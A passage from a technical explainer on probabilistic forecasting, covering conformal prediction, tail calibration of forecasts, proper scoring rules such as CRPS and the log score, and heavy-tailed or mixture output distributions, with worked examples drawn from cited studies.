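The method works because, if the past scores and the next one are *exchangeable* (every ordering of them is equally likely), the next score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, state that if no two scores are equal, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). For 365 cases and a 95% interval, that is between 95% and 95.3%, regardless of the shape of the errors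 or the quality of the model. Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that remapping through past PITs is a special case of conformal prediction if R divides by n + 1 instead of n.

The coverage guarantee is an average over many possible sets of past cases. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the true coverage varies from one set to another, following a beta distribution. With 365 past cases and a 99% interval, the coverage will be between about 98.3% and 99.8% nine times out of ten, so the miss rate could easily be 1.7% or 0.2% instead of the intended 1%.

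The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs, so the interval can miss too often in winter and too rarely in summer. No method can guarantee correct coverage for every input without much stronger assumptions. A good σ therefore still matters, because it determines how the interval's width varies from case to case. Scores based on the absolute error treat misses above and below alike, so skewed outcomes need a separate score for each side.

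Exchangeability often fails for time series. Demand grows, markets become more volatile, and errors from a calm year are a poor guide to errors in a turbulent one. A common adjustment is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one, which reduces the effective sample size.

### Beyond the largest past error

A 99.9% interval from 365 past cases would need the score with rank 366, which does not exist. By convention the interval is infinite, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A finite interval needs at least 999 past cases for 99.9% coverage and 9,999 for 99.99%. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) confirms that classical conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage beyond this limit, since that would require extrapolating past the range of the data.

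After n errors, the probability that the next one will be a new record is 1/(n+1) for any distribution, as long as the errors are exchangeable. Past errors do not show how large the new record will be. Suppose the largest of 365 errors is at its expected position, the quantile that 1 error in 366 exceeds. A new record then has a 0.6% chance of being at least 1.5 times as large as the old one if the errors are Gaussian, and a 17% chance if they follow a Student-t with ν = 5.

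Pasche and colleagues extrapolate with a formula from extreme value theory. Above a high threshold u, the tail of almost any distribution approaches a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

$$P(S>x\mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

S is the score, β sets the width and ξ sets the tail weight, which is 1/ν for a Student-t and 0 for a Gaussian. They fit β and ξ to the largest 5% of past scores and use the fit to estimate the quantile they need. Because this estimate is often too low in small samples, they instead use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. For example, for 99.9% coverage they might use the upper limit of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile.

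The method was tested on simulated Student-t errors with ν between about 3 and 10, using 1,000 to 10,000 past cases and target coverages from 99.9% to 99.999%. The classical intervals were infinite in most settings. The estimated quantile without the safety margin gave too little coverage when samples were small. With the margin, the most cautious version reached the target in every setting when the underlying quantile forecasts were exact, and fell slightly short in one setting when they came from a neural network. With 1,000 cases, however, the formula relies on 50 scores, and at the highest coverage level, computing the confidence limit caused numerical problems in 85% of runs.

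The test on real data used the daily flow of the river Aare at Bern, which has flooded the city several times. The models were trained on data from 1939 to 1951. Ten years of data were then used to size the intervals, with more weight on the same season, and the intervals were tested on the next 38 years. The extended method met its target at every level for every model, while the classical one gave too little coverage at moderately high levels and infinite intervals at the two highest. At 99.99%, though, a correct forecast would be expected to miss only 1.4 times in 38 years, so the test is very weak evidence about that level.

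The extension loses the main advantage of conformal prediction, which is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. Its intervals are reliable only if errors beyond the chosen threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution. That is a weaker assumption than a Student-t for the whole distribution, but it still can't be checked beyond the range of the data.

### Training with a tail penalty

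Instead of correcting forecasts afterwards, a forecaster can add a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training loss. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, minimise

$$\text{average CRPS}+\gamma\,\text{TMCB}$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. TMCB, for tail miscalibration, combines the two conditions of tail calibration. It multiplies the sorted excess PITs by the ratio of actual to forecast threshold exceedances, and measures their average distance from evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. A penalty on severity alone gave more uniform excess PITs but severely worsened every other measure. If the model can produce the true distribution, the penalty does not change the best solution, because the true distribution has no miscalibration. For a model with the wrong shape, the penalty changes which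 errors it makes.

The researchers corrected the UK Met Office's forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on data from January 2021 to March 2022. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded the threshold of 12.5 metres per second. They compared a linear model and a neural network, which both forecast a Gaussian truncated at zero, and a generative network, which draws 250 possible outcomes without assuming a shape for the distribution. As an alternative to the TMCB penalty, they added a second CRPS that counts only the region above the threshold.

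All three kinds of model were poorly calibrated in the tail when trained on the CRPS alone, although their overall PITs were close to uniform. The table shows how the results changed with γ = 5. The network figures are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Added to the loss | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, truncated Gaussian | TMCB | 4.8% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
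| Linear, truncated Gaussian | CRPS above the threshold | 0.1% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Network, truncated Gaussian | TMCB | 0.1% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
| Network, truncated Gaussian | CRPS above the threshold | 0.1% worse | 10% better | 49% better |
| Generative network | TMCB | 1.0% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |
| Generative network | CRPS above the threshold | 0.2% worse | 1% better | 49% better |

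The 187% increase is relative to a small overall calibration error in the linear model, and the gain in the tail was larger in absolute terms. There is still a trade-off. A truncated Gaussian has only a location and a scale, so the penalty can make its upper tail heavier only by moving or widening the whole distribution. Adding the CRPS above the threshold was safer than adding the penalty for both networks, although the two terms are on different scales and γ = 5 is not equally strong for both terms.

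The 100 truncated-Gaussian networks differed only in the randomness of training. Their CRPS and overall calibration were nearly identical, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others very poorly. Choosing a network by its CRPS therefore leaves its tail calibration largely to chance. Both additions to the loss made tail calibration much more alike across runs, and they helped the worst networks most.

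The generative network was miscalibrated in the tail in all 100 runs, so dropping the fixed distribution shape did not solve the problem here. This may be partly because its 250 draws give no probability to values above the largest draw. The researchers would have preferred a higher threshold, closer to the winds that cause damage, but had too little data.

### Correcting only the tail

Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, apply the same two conditions after training. Their method, PostTail, first fits a smooth three-parameter curve that maps the forecast probability of passing the threshold to the observed frequency. It then remaps the excess PITs using the distribution of past excess PITs. Finally, it joins the corrected tail to the rest of the forecast, where outcomes below the threshold keep their relative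 probabilities.

PostTail can correct calibration errors that ordinary remapping misses. In one simulation, two equally common groups had opposite errors that cancelled in the overall PITs. Ordinary remapping therefore had nothing to correct and left TMCB at 6.48 percentage points, while PostTail reduced it to 3.58. But PostTail pools all outcomes above the threshold, so opposite errors among those outcomes would still cancel.

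Shahroudi and Kull also compared the methods on eight public datasets, setting the threshold so that a tenth of the training outcomes exceeded it. They used 18% of each dataset for the correction and 10% for testing.

| Method | Tail miscalibration (TMCB, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the CRPS, no correction | 17.4 |
| Trained with the CRPS above the threshold added | 16.6 |
| Ordinary remapping | 16.5 |
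| Trained with the TMCB penalty | 15.0 |
| PostTail | 13.6 |
| Trained with the CRPS above the threshold added, then PostTail | 12.9 |

PostTail had a lower TMCB than ordinary remapping in 80 of 120 comparisons, but beat training with the penalty in only 23 of 40, which is not much better than chance.

Much of the remaining miscalibration is probably noise. The concrete dataset, one of the eight, has 1,030 measurements. About 103 of them are in the test set, and only about ten of those exceed the threshold. With ten exceedances, even perfect forecasts would have a TMCB of about 10 points, just because the excess PITs are randomly spaced.

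The same shortage of exceedances also limits the correction. In Shahroudi and Kull's simulations with very few exceedances, PostTail could make forecasts worse, including forecasts that were correct to begin with. Shrinking the correction towards no change in these cases removed most of that harm, but it also leaves the original tail mostly unchanged.

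## Comparing candidate distributions with scoring rules

Calibration checks can show that a distribution is wrong, but they can't rank two calibrated forecasters, even if one is much sharper. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to each forecast distribution and its outcome. The average score over a test period reflects both calibration and sharpness.

### Proper scores

A score S(F, y) for forecast F and outcome y is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. When lower is better, this means that for every true distribution G and every forecast F,

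$$E_{Y\sim G}[S(G,Y)]\le E_{Y\sim G}[S(F,Y)]$$

The score is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F is G.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this condition. Suppose a forecast's score is the density it assigned to the outcome, so that higher is better. In the demand example, the correct Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 300 MW, scores 0.00094 per MW on average. A Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 1 MW scores 0.00133, about 40% more, so this score rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. The log score, for which lower is better, removes this incentive. It averages about 45,000 for the overconfident forecast and 7.1 for the correct one.

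*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists both the log score and the CRPS as strictly proper. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome. The CRPS uses the whole cumulative distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

where the indicator is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form is easier to interpret. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast,

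$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, so that the score doesn't over-penalise spread that reflects real uncertainty. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one value.

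For a Student-t, with z = (y − μ)/s, the integral has a closed form:

$$s\left\{z\,[2F_\nu(z)-1]+2f_\nu(z)\,\frac{\nu+z^2}{\nu-1}-\frac{2\sqrt\nu}{\nu-1}\,\frac{B(\frac12,\nu-\frac12)}{B(\frac12,\frac\nu2)^2}\right\}$$

F_ν and f_ν are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard Student-t, and B(a, b) is Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), the guide to an R package, restricts the formula to ν above 1 because the mean distance is infinite otherwise. The documentation of scoringrules, a Python library, has a misprint in the last denominator, where only ν/2 is squared instead of the whole beta function. With ν = 5, that version gives a negative score to a forecast centred exactly on the outcome, but a CRPS cannot be negative. As ν grows, the formula approaches the Gaussian one, σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}.

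The *quantile loss* scores one quantile at a time. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α, the loss is α(y − q) when the outcome y is above q and (1 − α)(q − y) when it is below. For a 99% quantile, each megawatt of demand above the forecast adds 0.99 to the loss, and each megawatt below it adds 0.01. The CRPS equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, so the far tail makes up only a small part of it.

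### A Student-t against a Gaussian with the same variance

Suppose demand errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 5 and a standard deviation of 300 MW. One forecaster uses that distribution, and another uses a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. Errors in the table are in units of that standard deviation, so a CRPS of 1 means 300 MW.

| Error | Log score, Gaussian | Log score, Student-t | CRPS, Gaussian | CRPS, Student-t |
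|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.87 | 2.44 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 18.92 | 8.41 | 5.44 | 5.46 |
| Average over all errors | 1.419 | 1.372 | 0.5385 | 0.5360 |

The Gaussian's average log score is worse by 0.047 nats per forecast (a *nat* is the unit of log score when using natural logarithms). Its average CRPS is worse by only 0.0025, which is 0.5%, or about 0.75 MW. A percentage difference in log score isn't meaningful, because measuring demand in gigawatts instead of megawatts subtracts 6.9 from every log score, which changes the percentage but not the gap between forecasters.

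For an error of 6 standard deviations, the log loss is 18.9 nats under the Gaussian and 8.4 under the Student-t. This gap of 10.5 nats is 224 times the average gap per forecast. About 1 in 280 errors exceeds 4 standard deviations, and these errors account for more than half of the Gaussian's expected loss.

The CRPS, by contrast, gives the Gaussian a slightly better score for the same error. Far from the forecast, the CRPS is roughly the absolute error minus half the average distance between two draws, and that distance is a little larger for the Gaussian. The Student-t has the better CRPS only for errors smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, which make up about 59% of cases. A better CRPS for a Student-t is therefore mostly evidence about the middle of the distribution.

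The quantile loss falls between the two, depending on the level:

| Quantile | Loss, Gaussian | Loss, Student-t | Gaussian worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.7 MW | 33.6 MW | 0.2% |
| 99% | 10.5 MW | 10.3 MW | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 2.4 MW | 1.7 MW | 37% |

A large expected gap in score can still be hard to detect if the gap varies a lot between forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual way to compare two forecasters, divides the average gap by its standard error. Here the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.93 nats for the log score and 0.028 for the CRPS. With the log score, the expected gap of 0.047 nats reaches two standard errors after about (2 × 0.93/0.047)² ≈ 1,600 independent forecasts, though this figure is rough because the log-score gap is heavy-tailed. With the CRPS, it takes about 500. A CRPS difference of half a percent can therefore be solid evidence, while a much larger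 log-score difference may come from a few extreme outcomes.

### When every candidate is wrong

A proper score guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it doesn't fix the order of the other distributions. In practice, usually none of the candidates is the true distribution, so different proper scores can rank them differently.

Two Gaussians show the problem. With the same Student-t errors, the log score is best at a standard deviation of 300 MW, the true value. The CRPS is best at about 265 MW. Comparing these two forecasts, the log score favours 300 MW by 0.017 nats, while the CRPS favours 265 MW, at 161.0 MW against 161.6. Neither forecast is correct, and their intervals miss in different ways:

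| Nominal level | Coverage at σ = 300 MW (log score) | Coverage at σ = 265 MW (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.6% | 52.3% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 88.0% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

The CRPS fit is closer to nominal in the middle and further from it in the tail. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) proves a related asymmetry. For a Gaussian and several other families, the log score penalises a forecast that is too narrow by a given factor more than one that is too wide by the same factor, and the CRPS does the reverse. If the true standard deviation is 1, forecasting a standard deviation of 2 adds 0.32 to the expected log score and forecasting 0.5 adds 0.81. The same forecasts add 0.092 and 0.046 to the expected CRPS.

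*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that, given unlimited test data, all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way if three conditions hold: one forecaster has all the information the other has, neither model contains estimation error, and both models are correctly specified. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Almost no real comparison between a Gaussian and a Student-t meets all three.

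One of Patton's simulations imitates daily US stock returns, with changing volatility and errors from a Student-t that is skewed towards losses. It compares two forecasts. One is a Gaussian with the variance of the past 100 days, and the other is the empirical distribution of those days, which can show the skew but is noisier. Over 10,000 simulated days, the Gaussian had the better ordinary CRPS, but the empirical distribution had the better score when Patton weighted the CRPS towards the left tail, where the large losses are.

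Another simulation showed that the ranking can also depend on the quantile. One forecaster knew each day's expected return but assumed constant volatility, and the other knew the volatility but not the expected return. For the 5% quantile, the forecaster who knew the volatility scored better under every loss function that Patton tried. For the 25% quantile, the ranking changed with the loss function, even though every function was valid for that quantile.

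Patton concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should name one score beforehand, so that forecasters can fit their models with it in mind. A grid operator who buys reserves up to the 99% quantile, for example, would name the quantile loss at 99%. Averaging several scores instead can hide a real advantage on the one that matters. With little data, however, a statistically more efficient method such as maximum likelihood can score better than fitting directly to the named score, even though it optimizes a slightly different target.

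### Scoring only the extreme cases

Comparing forecasters only on the evenings when demand was extreme breaks propriety, even if large misses matter most. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with an outcome that is Gaussian around a daily mean μ with variance 2/3, where μ varies with variance 1/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ, the "unconditional" one issues the long-run distribution every day, and the "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their scores over 10,000 simulated cases, first on all of them and then on the highest 5% of outcomes.

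| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist ranks last when all cases are scored but first when only the extreme ones are. Selecting cases by outcome amounts to multiplying the score by a weight w(y), and the forecast with the best expected score is then proportional to w(y) times the true density. If only evenings above 8,600 MW count, the best forecast removes all the probability below 8,600 MW and rescales the rest, so every evening it gives a 100% chance to something that happens on about 2.5% of them.

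The same reversal appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared forecasts of quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model with changing volatility and coefficients beat a simpler one with constant volatility on both scores, for both variables, one and four quarters ahead. When only the most extreme tenth of quarters was scored, the simpler model won all eight comparisons. On the restricted CRPS, every model also seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one, which makes no sense. The restricted scores used only about ten of the 106 quarters in the test period.

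### Threshold-weighted scores

The weight can stay if it applies to the values at which the score checks the forecast, instead of to the outcome. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(x)\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

With w(x) equal to 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, the threshold-weighted CRPS still scores every case. An evening of 8,000 MW, which is below r, adds to the score of a forecaster who gave too much probability to demand above r. The *censored log score* also scores every case. If the outcome is above r, the score is minus the log of the forecast density at the outcome, and if it is below, minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to staying below. Both scores are proper, and both rank the perfect forecaster first again in the simulation with the extremist. For US growth and inflation, Lerch and colleagues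 reported only the threshold-weighted CRPS, which mostly restored the ranking from all quarters. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) derives a closed form of the threshold-weighted CRPS for the Student-t, which makes it practical as a training loss too.

These scores are unreliable when few outcomes pass the threshold. If none do, the score depends only on the forecast probability above r, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better, even if it is wrong. For example, if the threshold is 9,200 MW, 4 standard deviations above the centre, and demand never passes it during the test period, the censored log score is 0.00003 per forecast for the Gaussian and 0.0018 for the Student-t with ν = 5. Even if the Student-t is exactly right, 100 independent evenings will include none above 9,200 MW about 84% of the time,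 so a forecaster who relies on this score would usually choose the wrong distribution.

In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a Gaussian left half and a Student-t-like right half. They compared a Gaussian forecast with an equal mixture of the Gaussian and the true distribution. The mixture has to be the better forecast under any proper score. As the threshold in the weighted scores rose, tests based on those scores identified the better forecast less often, and tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score increasingly favored the Gaussian.

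Weighted scores weren't much better at detecting differences in the other simulations. When one of two candidates is the true distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test uses the total difference in ordinary log scores, so discarding the middle of the distribution can only lose information. But the lemma assumes an exactly known rejection threshold, whereas the Diebold–Mariano test estimates the standard error, and one huge forecast error inflates both the log-score gap and its standard error. This is probably why the test found the better forecast more often with the ordinary CRPS than with the log score when the data were heavy-tailed, as the sample sizes calculated above would suggest.

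*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, even with unlimited data, expected scores can't separate forecasts by purely extreme features such as the tail index, which for a Student-t is set by ν. Suppose, for example, that the true density g has a lighter tail than t₂, the Student-t density with ν = 2, and a forecaster reports the mixture 0.999g + 0.001t₂. This forecast has the tail index of t₂, but its density is never below 0.999g, so its expected log score is at most −log 0.999 ≈ 0.001 worse than that of g. Reducing the weight on t₂ makes this gap as small as one likes without changing the tail index. Scores can still compare forecast probabilities at thresholds that the data reach, but they can't identify the power law beyond them.

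### Two fits of the same temperature forecasts

Fitting a model with both the log score and the CRPS provides a check on its shape, since the two fits agree when the distribution family is right and usually disagree when it is wrong. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) tried this on temperature forecasts for central Europe in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. Weather services often correct their models with a regression that forecasts a Gaussian. Many studies had fitted this regression by the CRPS because doing so seemed to give sharper and better calibrated forecasts than maximum likelihood, which is the same as fitting by the log score.

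The published study uses 11 stations in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland. The earlier working paper, *Estimation methods for non-homogeneous regression models* (2017), lists 12, but both versions report the same 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2011 to 2016. The inputs were the mean and standard deviation of 50 simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The researchers fitted 311 separate regressions, one for each station and lead time, with lead times from 6 to 96 hours in steps of three. The centre depended on the mean of the simulations and the time of year, and the width depended on their standard deviation. They tried a Gaussian, a Student-t with one ν per regression, and a logistic distribution, whose tails lie between the two. They fitted each regression once by the log score and once by the CRPS, and tested the fits with ten-fold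 cross-validation.

At an Alpine station where the weather model resolves the valleys badly, the Gaussian fitted with the log score had wider 90% intervals than the one fitted with CRPS. The log-score intervals contained too many outcomes at certain lead times, and the CRPS intervals contained too few. The calculation for ν = 5 shows the same pattern, with coverage of 91.3% for the log score and 88.0% for CRPS. In the PIT histogram for 24 hours ahead, the log-score fit had a hump in the middle. The CRPS fit had a smaller hump but also peaks at both ends, which shows that its sharper forecasts gave the tails too little probability. With a Student-t, the two fits were nearly identical, and both histograms were almost flat.

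The heavy-tailed families also scored better than the Gaussian in most comparisons across all stations. The table shows the share of the 311 regressions in which each family scored better than a Gaussian fitted the same way.

| Family | Fitted by | Better CRPS | Better log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic | Log score | 76% | 82% |
| Student-t | CRPS | 80% | 93% |
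| Student-t | Log score | 86% | 97% |

The gains were frequent but small. In the working paper's plots, the average CRPS values of the six versions differ by at most about 0.3%. This is consistent with the CRPS depending little on tail weight. The median ν was about 9 for the log-score fits and 11 for the CRPS fits. A Student-t with ν = 9 has the same kurtosis as a logistic distribution, which may be why the simpler logistic did nearly as well.

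The Student-t wasn't always the better choice. For 18-hour-ahead forecasts pooled over all stations, its tails were too heavy, with too few outcomes in the end bins of the PIT histogram, while the logistic was almost perfectly calibrated. This is odd because the fit could have raised ν to give lighter tails. Gebetsberger and colleagues suspect that a single ν for the whole year was too simple. Another possible reason is that a few very large errors dominate the estimate of ν, whereas each end bin covers 5% of the forecast probability and so depends on more moderate errors.

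Simulations confirmed the reasoning behind the check. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 forecasts and logistic errors, both logistic fits recovered the true parameters, and the log score was slightly more precise. The two Gaussian fits had different widths, and the log score again gave the larger one. With 50,000 forecasts, the difference between the logistic fits disappeared, but the Gaussian fits were still miscalibrated. When the errors were Gaussian and the model was logistic, the two fits also differed, mostly in the tails.

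In the demand example, we can calculate how large a gap between the log-score and CRPS fits counts as evidence against Gaussian errors. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimate of σ has a variance of 0.5σ²/n when fitted by the log score and about 0.62σ²/n when fitted by the CRPS. The log-score estimate is the most efficient one possible, so the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the difference of their variances, 0.12σ²/n. With 365 independent errors, the two estimates should therefore differ by about 1.8% of σ, or 5 MW. For Student-t errors with ν = 5, the expected gap is 35 MW, about seven times as large.

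A gap between the two fits can come from heavy-tailed noise or from a Gaussian model that misses real changes in variance. In the second case, the remedy is a better estimate of σ. Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can find the right width for a distribution with the wrong shape.

### Output heads for financial series

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, used scores to test whether the output distribution matters more than the rest of the network. They trained four network designs (TimesNet, DLinear, N-BEATS and iTransformer) with three heads each on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023, forecasting 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The first head gave a single value, the second a Gaussian, and the third a mixture of four Gaussians. To compute a CRPS for the point head, they added Gaussian noise with the standard deviation of its training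 errors, which made its forecast a Gaussian with constant width.

Averaged over networks and horizons, mixture heads reduced CRPS by 3.6% and Gaussian heads by 1.2% relative to TimesNet with a point head, while point heads increased it by 0.1%. Changing the network under a point head made less than 1% difference. On squared error, a statistical comparison of all 12 combinations of network and head did not exclude any as inferior, so the heads differed mainly in how they described uncertainty, and hardly at all in their central forecasts.

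Tail weight alone probably doesn't explain the mixture's lead of 2.4 percentage points over the Gaussian. The returns have a kurtosis of about 6, which matches a Student-t with ν = 6, and a Gaussian with the right variance would have a CRPS less than 0.5% worse than that distribution's. The mixture can also represent skew, and it may have learned better widths.

He and Zhang repeated the experiment on four daily series. The table gives the average reduction in CRPS for each head, so a negative number means the head did worse than the baseline.

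| Series | Point | Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, monthly | −0.1% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| VIX volatility index, daily | −0.1% | −24.4% | 3.8% |
| Ten-year US Treasury yield, daily | −2.1% | −4.7% | −0.6% |
| Euro–dollar returns, daily | 0.0% | −7.0% | −0.1% |

The paper's text gives euro–dollar figures of −9.0% for the Gaussian and 0.15% for the mixture, which differ from those in its table, so small differences in the euro–dollar results mean little.

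The most striking result is the Gaussian's −24.4% on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility that jumps in crises. He and Zhang attribute it to the index's long upper tail, which one Gaussian can't represent, but a wrong tail alone rarely worsens CRPS much. The Gaussian head's central forecasts also had nearly four times the squared error of repeating the last value, whereas the mixture's error was only about 5% above that baseline. The spikes seem to have distorted both the centre and the width during training on the log score, as outliers do in any Gaussian fit. The −24.4% is good evidence against training a Gaussian head on such a series, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian shape.

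One month ahead, the mixture's quantile loss on monthly returns was 8.9% lower than the point head's at the 5% quantile but 7.2% higher at the 1% quantile. He and Zhang attribute the higher loss to the mixture's light, Gaussian tails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the point head's distribution is a single Gaussian, whose tails are no heavier. The point head's constant width, learned from many decades of returns, may have been about right at 1% by chance. The 1% comparison is also noisy, because only about six months in the five 128-month test periods should fall below a 1% quantile. The study also estimated each quantile from 500 random draws, so the 1% quantile was roughly the fifth smallest draw.

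The number of test periods limits the other conclusions too. The significance tests compare averages over five periods, which leaves four degrees of freedom, and He and Zhang call them suggestive. N-BEATS with a mixture head has a headline gain of 6.4% one month ahead, but the 95% confidence interval, −2.3% to 3.9%, excludes that figure. The same model passed Kupiec's test of its 1% quantile in all five periods. But with 128 months and 1.3 expected misses, any count from zero to four passes, and four misses would be about three times the intended rate.

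None of the study's neural networks had a Student-t head. Only the GARCH comparison models included a skewed Student-t. One month ahead, GARCH with skewed Student-t errors reduced the CRPS by 0.3%, while GARCH with Gaussian errors raised it by 0.75%. Even this comparison is doubtful, because another table gives a 14.6% reduction for what looks like the same Gaussian GARCH model. The study supports a flexible head over a Gaussian one on stock returns and the VIX, but it can't show whether a Student-t head would have done as well as the mixture.

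## Replacing the single fixed shape

A forecaster whose errors fit neither a Gaussian nor a Student-t can use a more flexible output, but it will need more data. The smallest change is to add a skew parameter. Mixtures, binned distributions and sets of quantiles let the rest of the shape vary too, while a separate tail model adds flexibility only at the extremes. All of these still need an assumption about outcomes rarer than any in the data.

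### Adding skew to a Student-t

The version that Peignon and colleagues use in their forecasts of bubbles multiplies the ordinary Student-t density by a factor that favours one side:

$$f(y)=\frac{2}{s}\,t_\nu(z)\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(\lambda z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}}\right),\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{s}$$

Here t and T are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Student-t, with the degrees of freedom as subscripts, and λ sets the skew. When λ is 0, T equals one half everywhere and the formula gives the ordinary Student-t. A positive λ shifts probability toward higher values. With ν = 4 and λ = 1, the density far above μ is about 25 times the density at the same distance below it.

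That ratio approaches a constant, so both tails still fall as the same power of the distance. The skewed Student-t can therefore describe prices that jump further up than down, but not a quantity with a long upper tail and a hard floor at zero. The distribution also has only one peak.

### Adding densities together

A mixture is a weighted sum of simple densities:

$$f(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,f_k(y),\qquad \pi_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k=1$$

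With Student-t components, each fₖ has its own centre, scale and degrees of freedom, which the network computes from the inputs along with the weights πₖ. For the machine that draws either 0 or 100 units of power, two equally weighted components centred at 0 and 100 put the probability around those values. Components with different widths and centres can also produce a skewed distribution.

A mixture with enough components can approximate almost any density in the region where the data lie. Further out, the component with the heaviest tail determines how fast the density falls. A mixture of Gaussians therefore still has Gaussian tails, which He and Zhang blamed for their mixture's poor score at the 1% quantile of stock returns.

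Training also fails easily with mixtures. One component can center on a single value and shrink its scale toward zero, which raises the likelihood without limit because the other components keep the density of every other outcome above zero. A single Student-t with ν above 2 can have this problem only when more than two-thirds of the values are identical.

Peignon and colleagues combined the mixture with the skewed Student-t. Their network outputs two skewed components, which can represent the two peaks of a forecast made during a bubble. Because extreme values were too rare for ordinary training, they sampled these values more often and gave them more weight in the loss. If 100 of 10,000 values are extreme, each counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, so together they count about as much as all the rest. This makes the network exaggerate extremes, so they finally corrected the forecasts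 using the PITs of another 10,000 values.

On simulated series, the network's 95% intervals for two-peaked forecasts covered 84% to 94% of outcomes, depending on the setting. Crashes became more frequent as the forecast crash probability rose, but the probabilities could be far off. In the worst case, a crash followed 45% of the forecasts that gave it a 10–20% chance.

### Toto 1.0 and its 24 components

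Toto, a foundation model from Datadog, forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as processor load, error rates and response times. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) report in *This Time is Different* that they first tried a mixture of Gaussians, but the extreme outliers and skew in these data made training unstable. They switched to a mixture of 24 Student-t components, each with ν above 2. The model outputs 96 numbers for each time step, compared with three for a single Student-t.

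Even with a mixture output, the log score alone was not a good enough training loss. Cohen and colleagues gave it a weight of 57% and gave the other 43% to a robust loss, one whose gradient shrinks for large errors, on the mixture's mean. Training on the log score alone made the log score on held-out data 11.1% worse. They suggest that the robust loss stabilises training.

In the same experiments, replacing the mixture with a single Student-t raised the held-out log score, where lower is better, by 27.2%. This is the clearest published evidence in the Toto work for a more flexible shape, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because a percentage change in log score depends on the units of the data. The experiment also didn't include a Gaussian head, so it can't show how much of a mixture's improvement over a Gaussian a single Student-t already provides.

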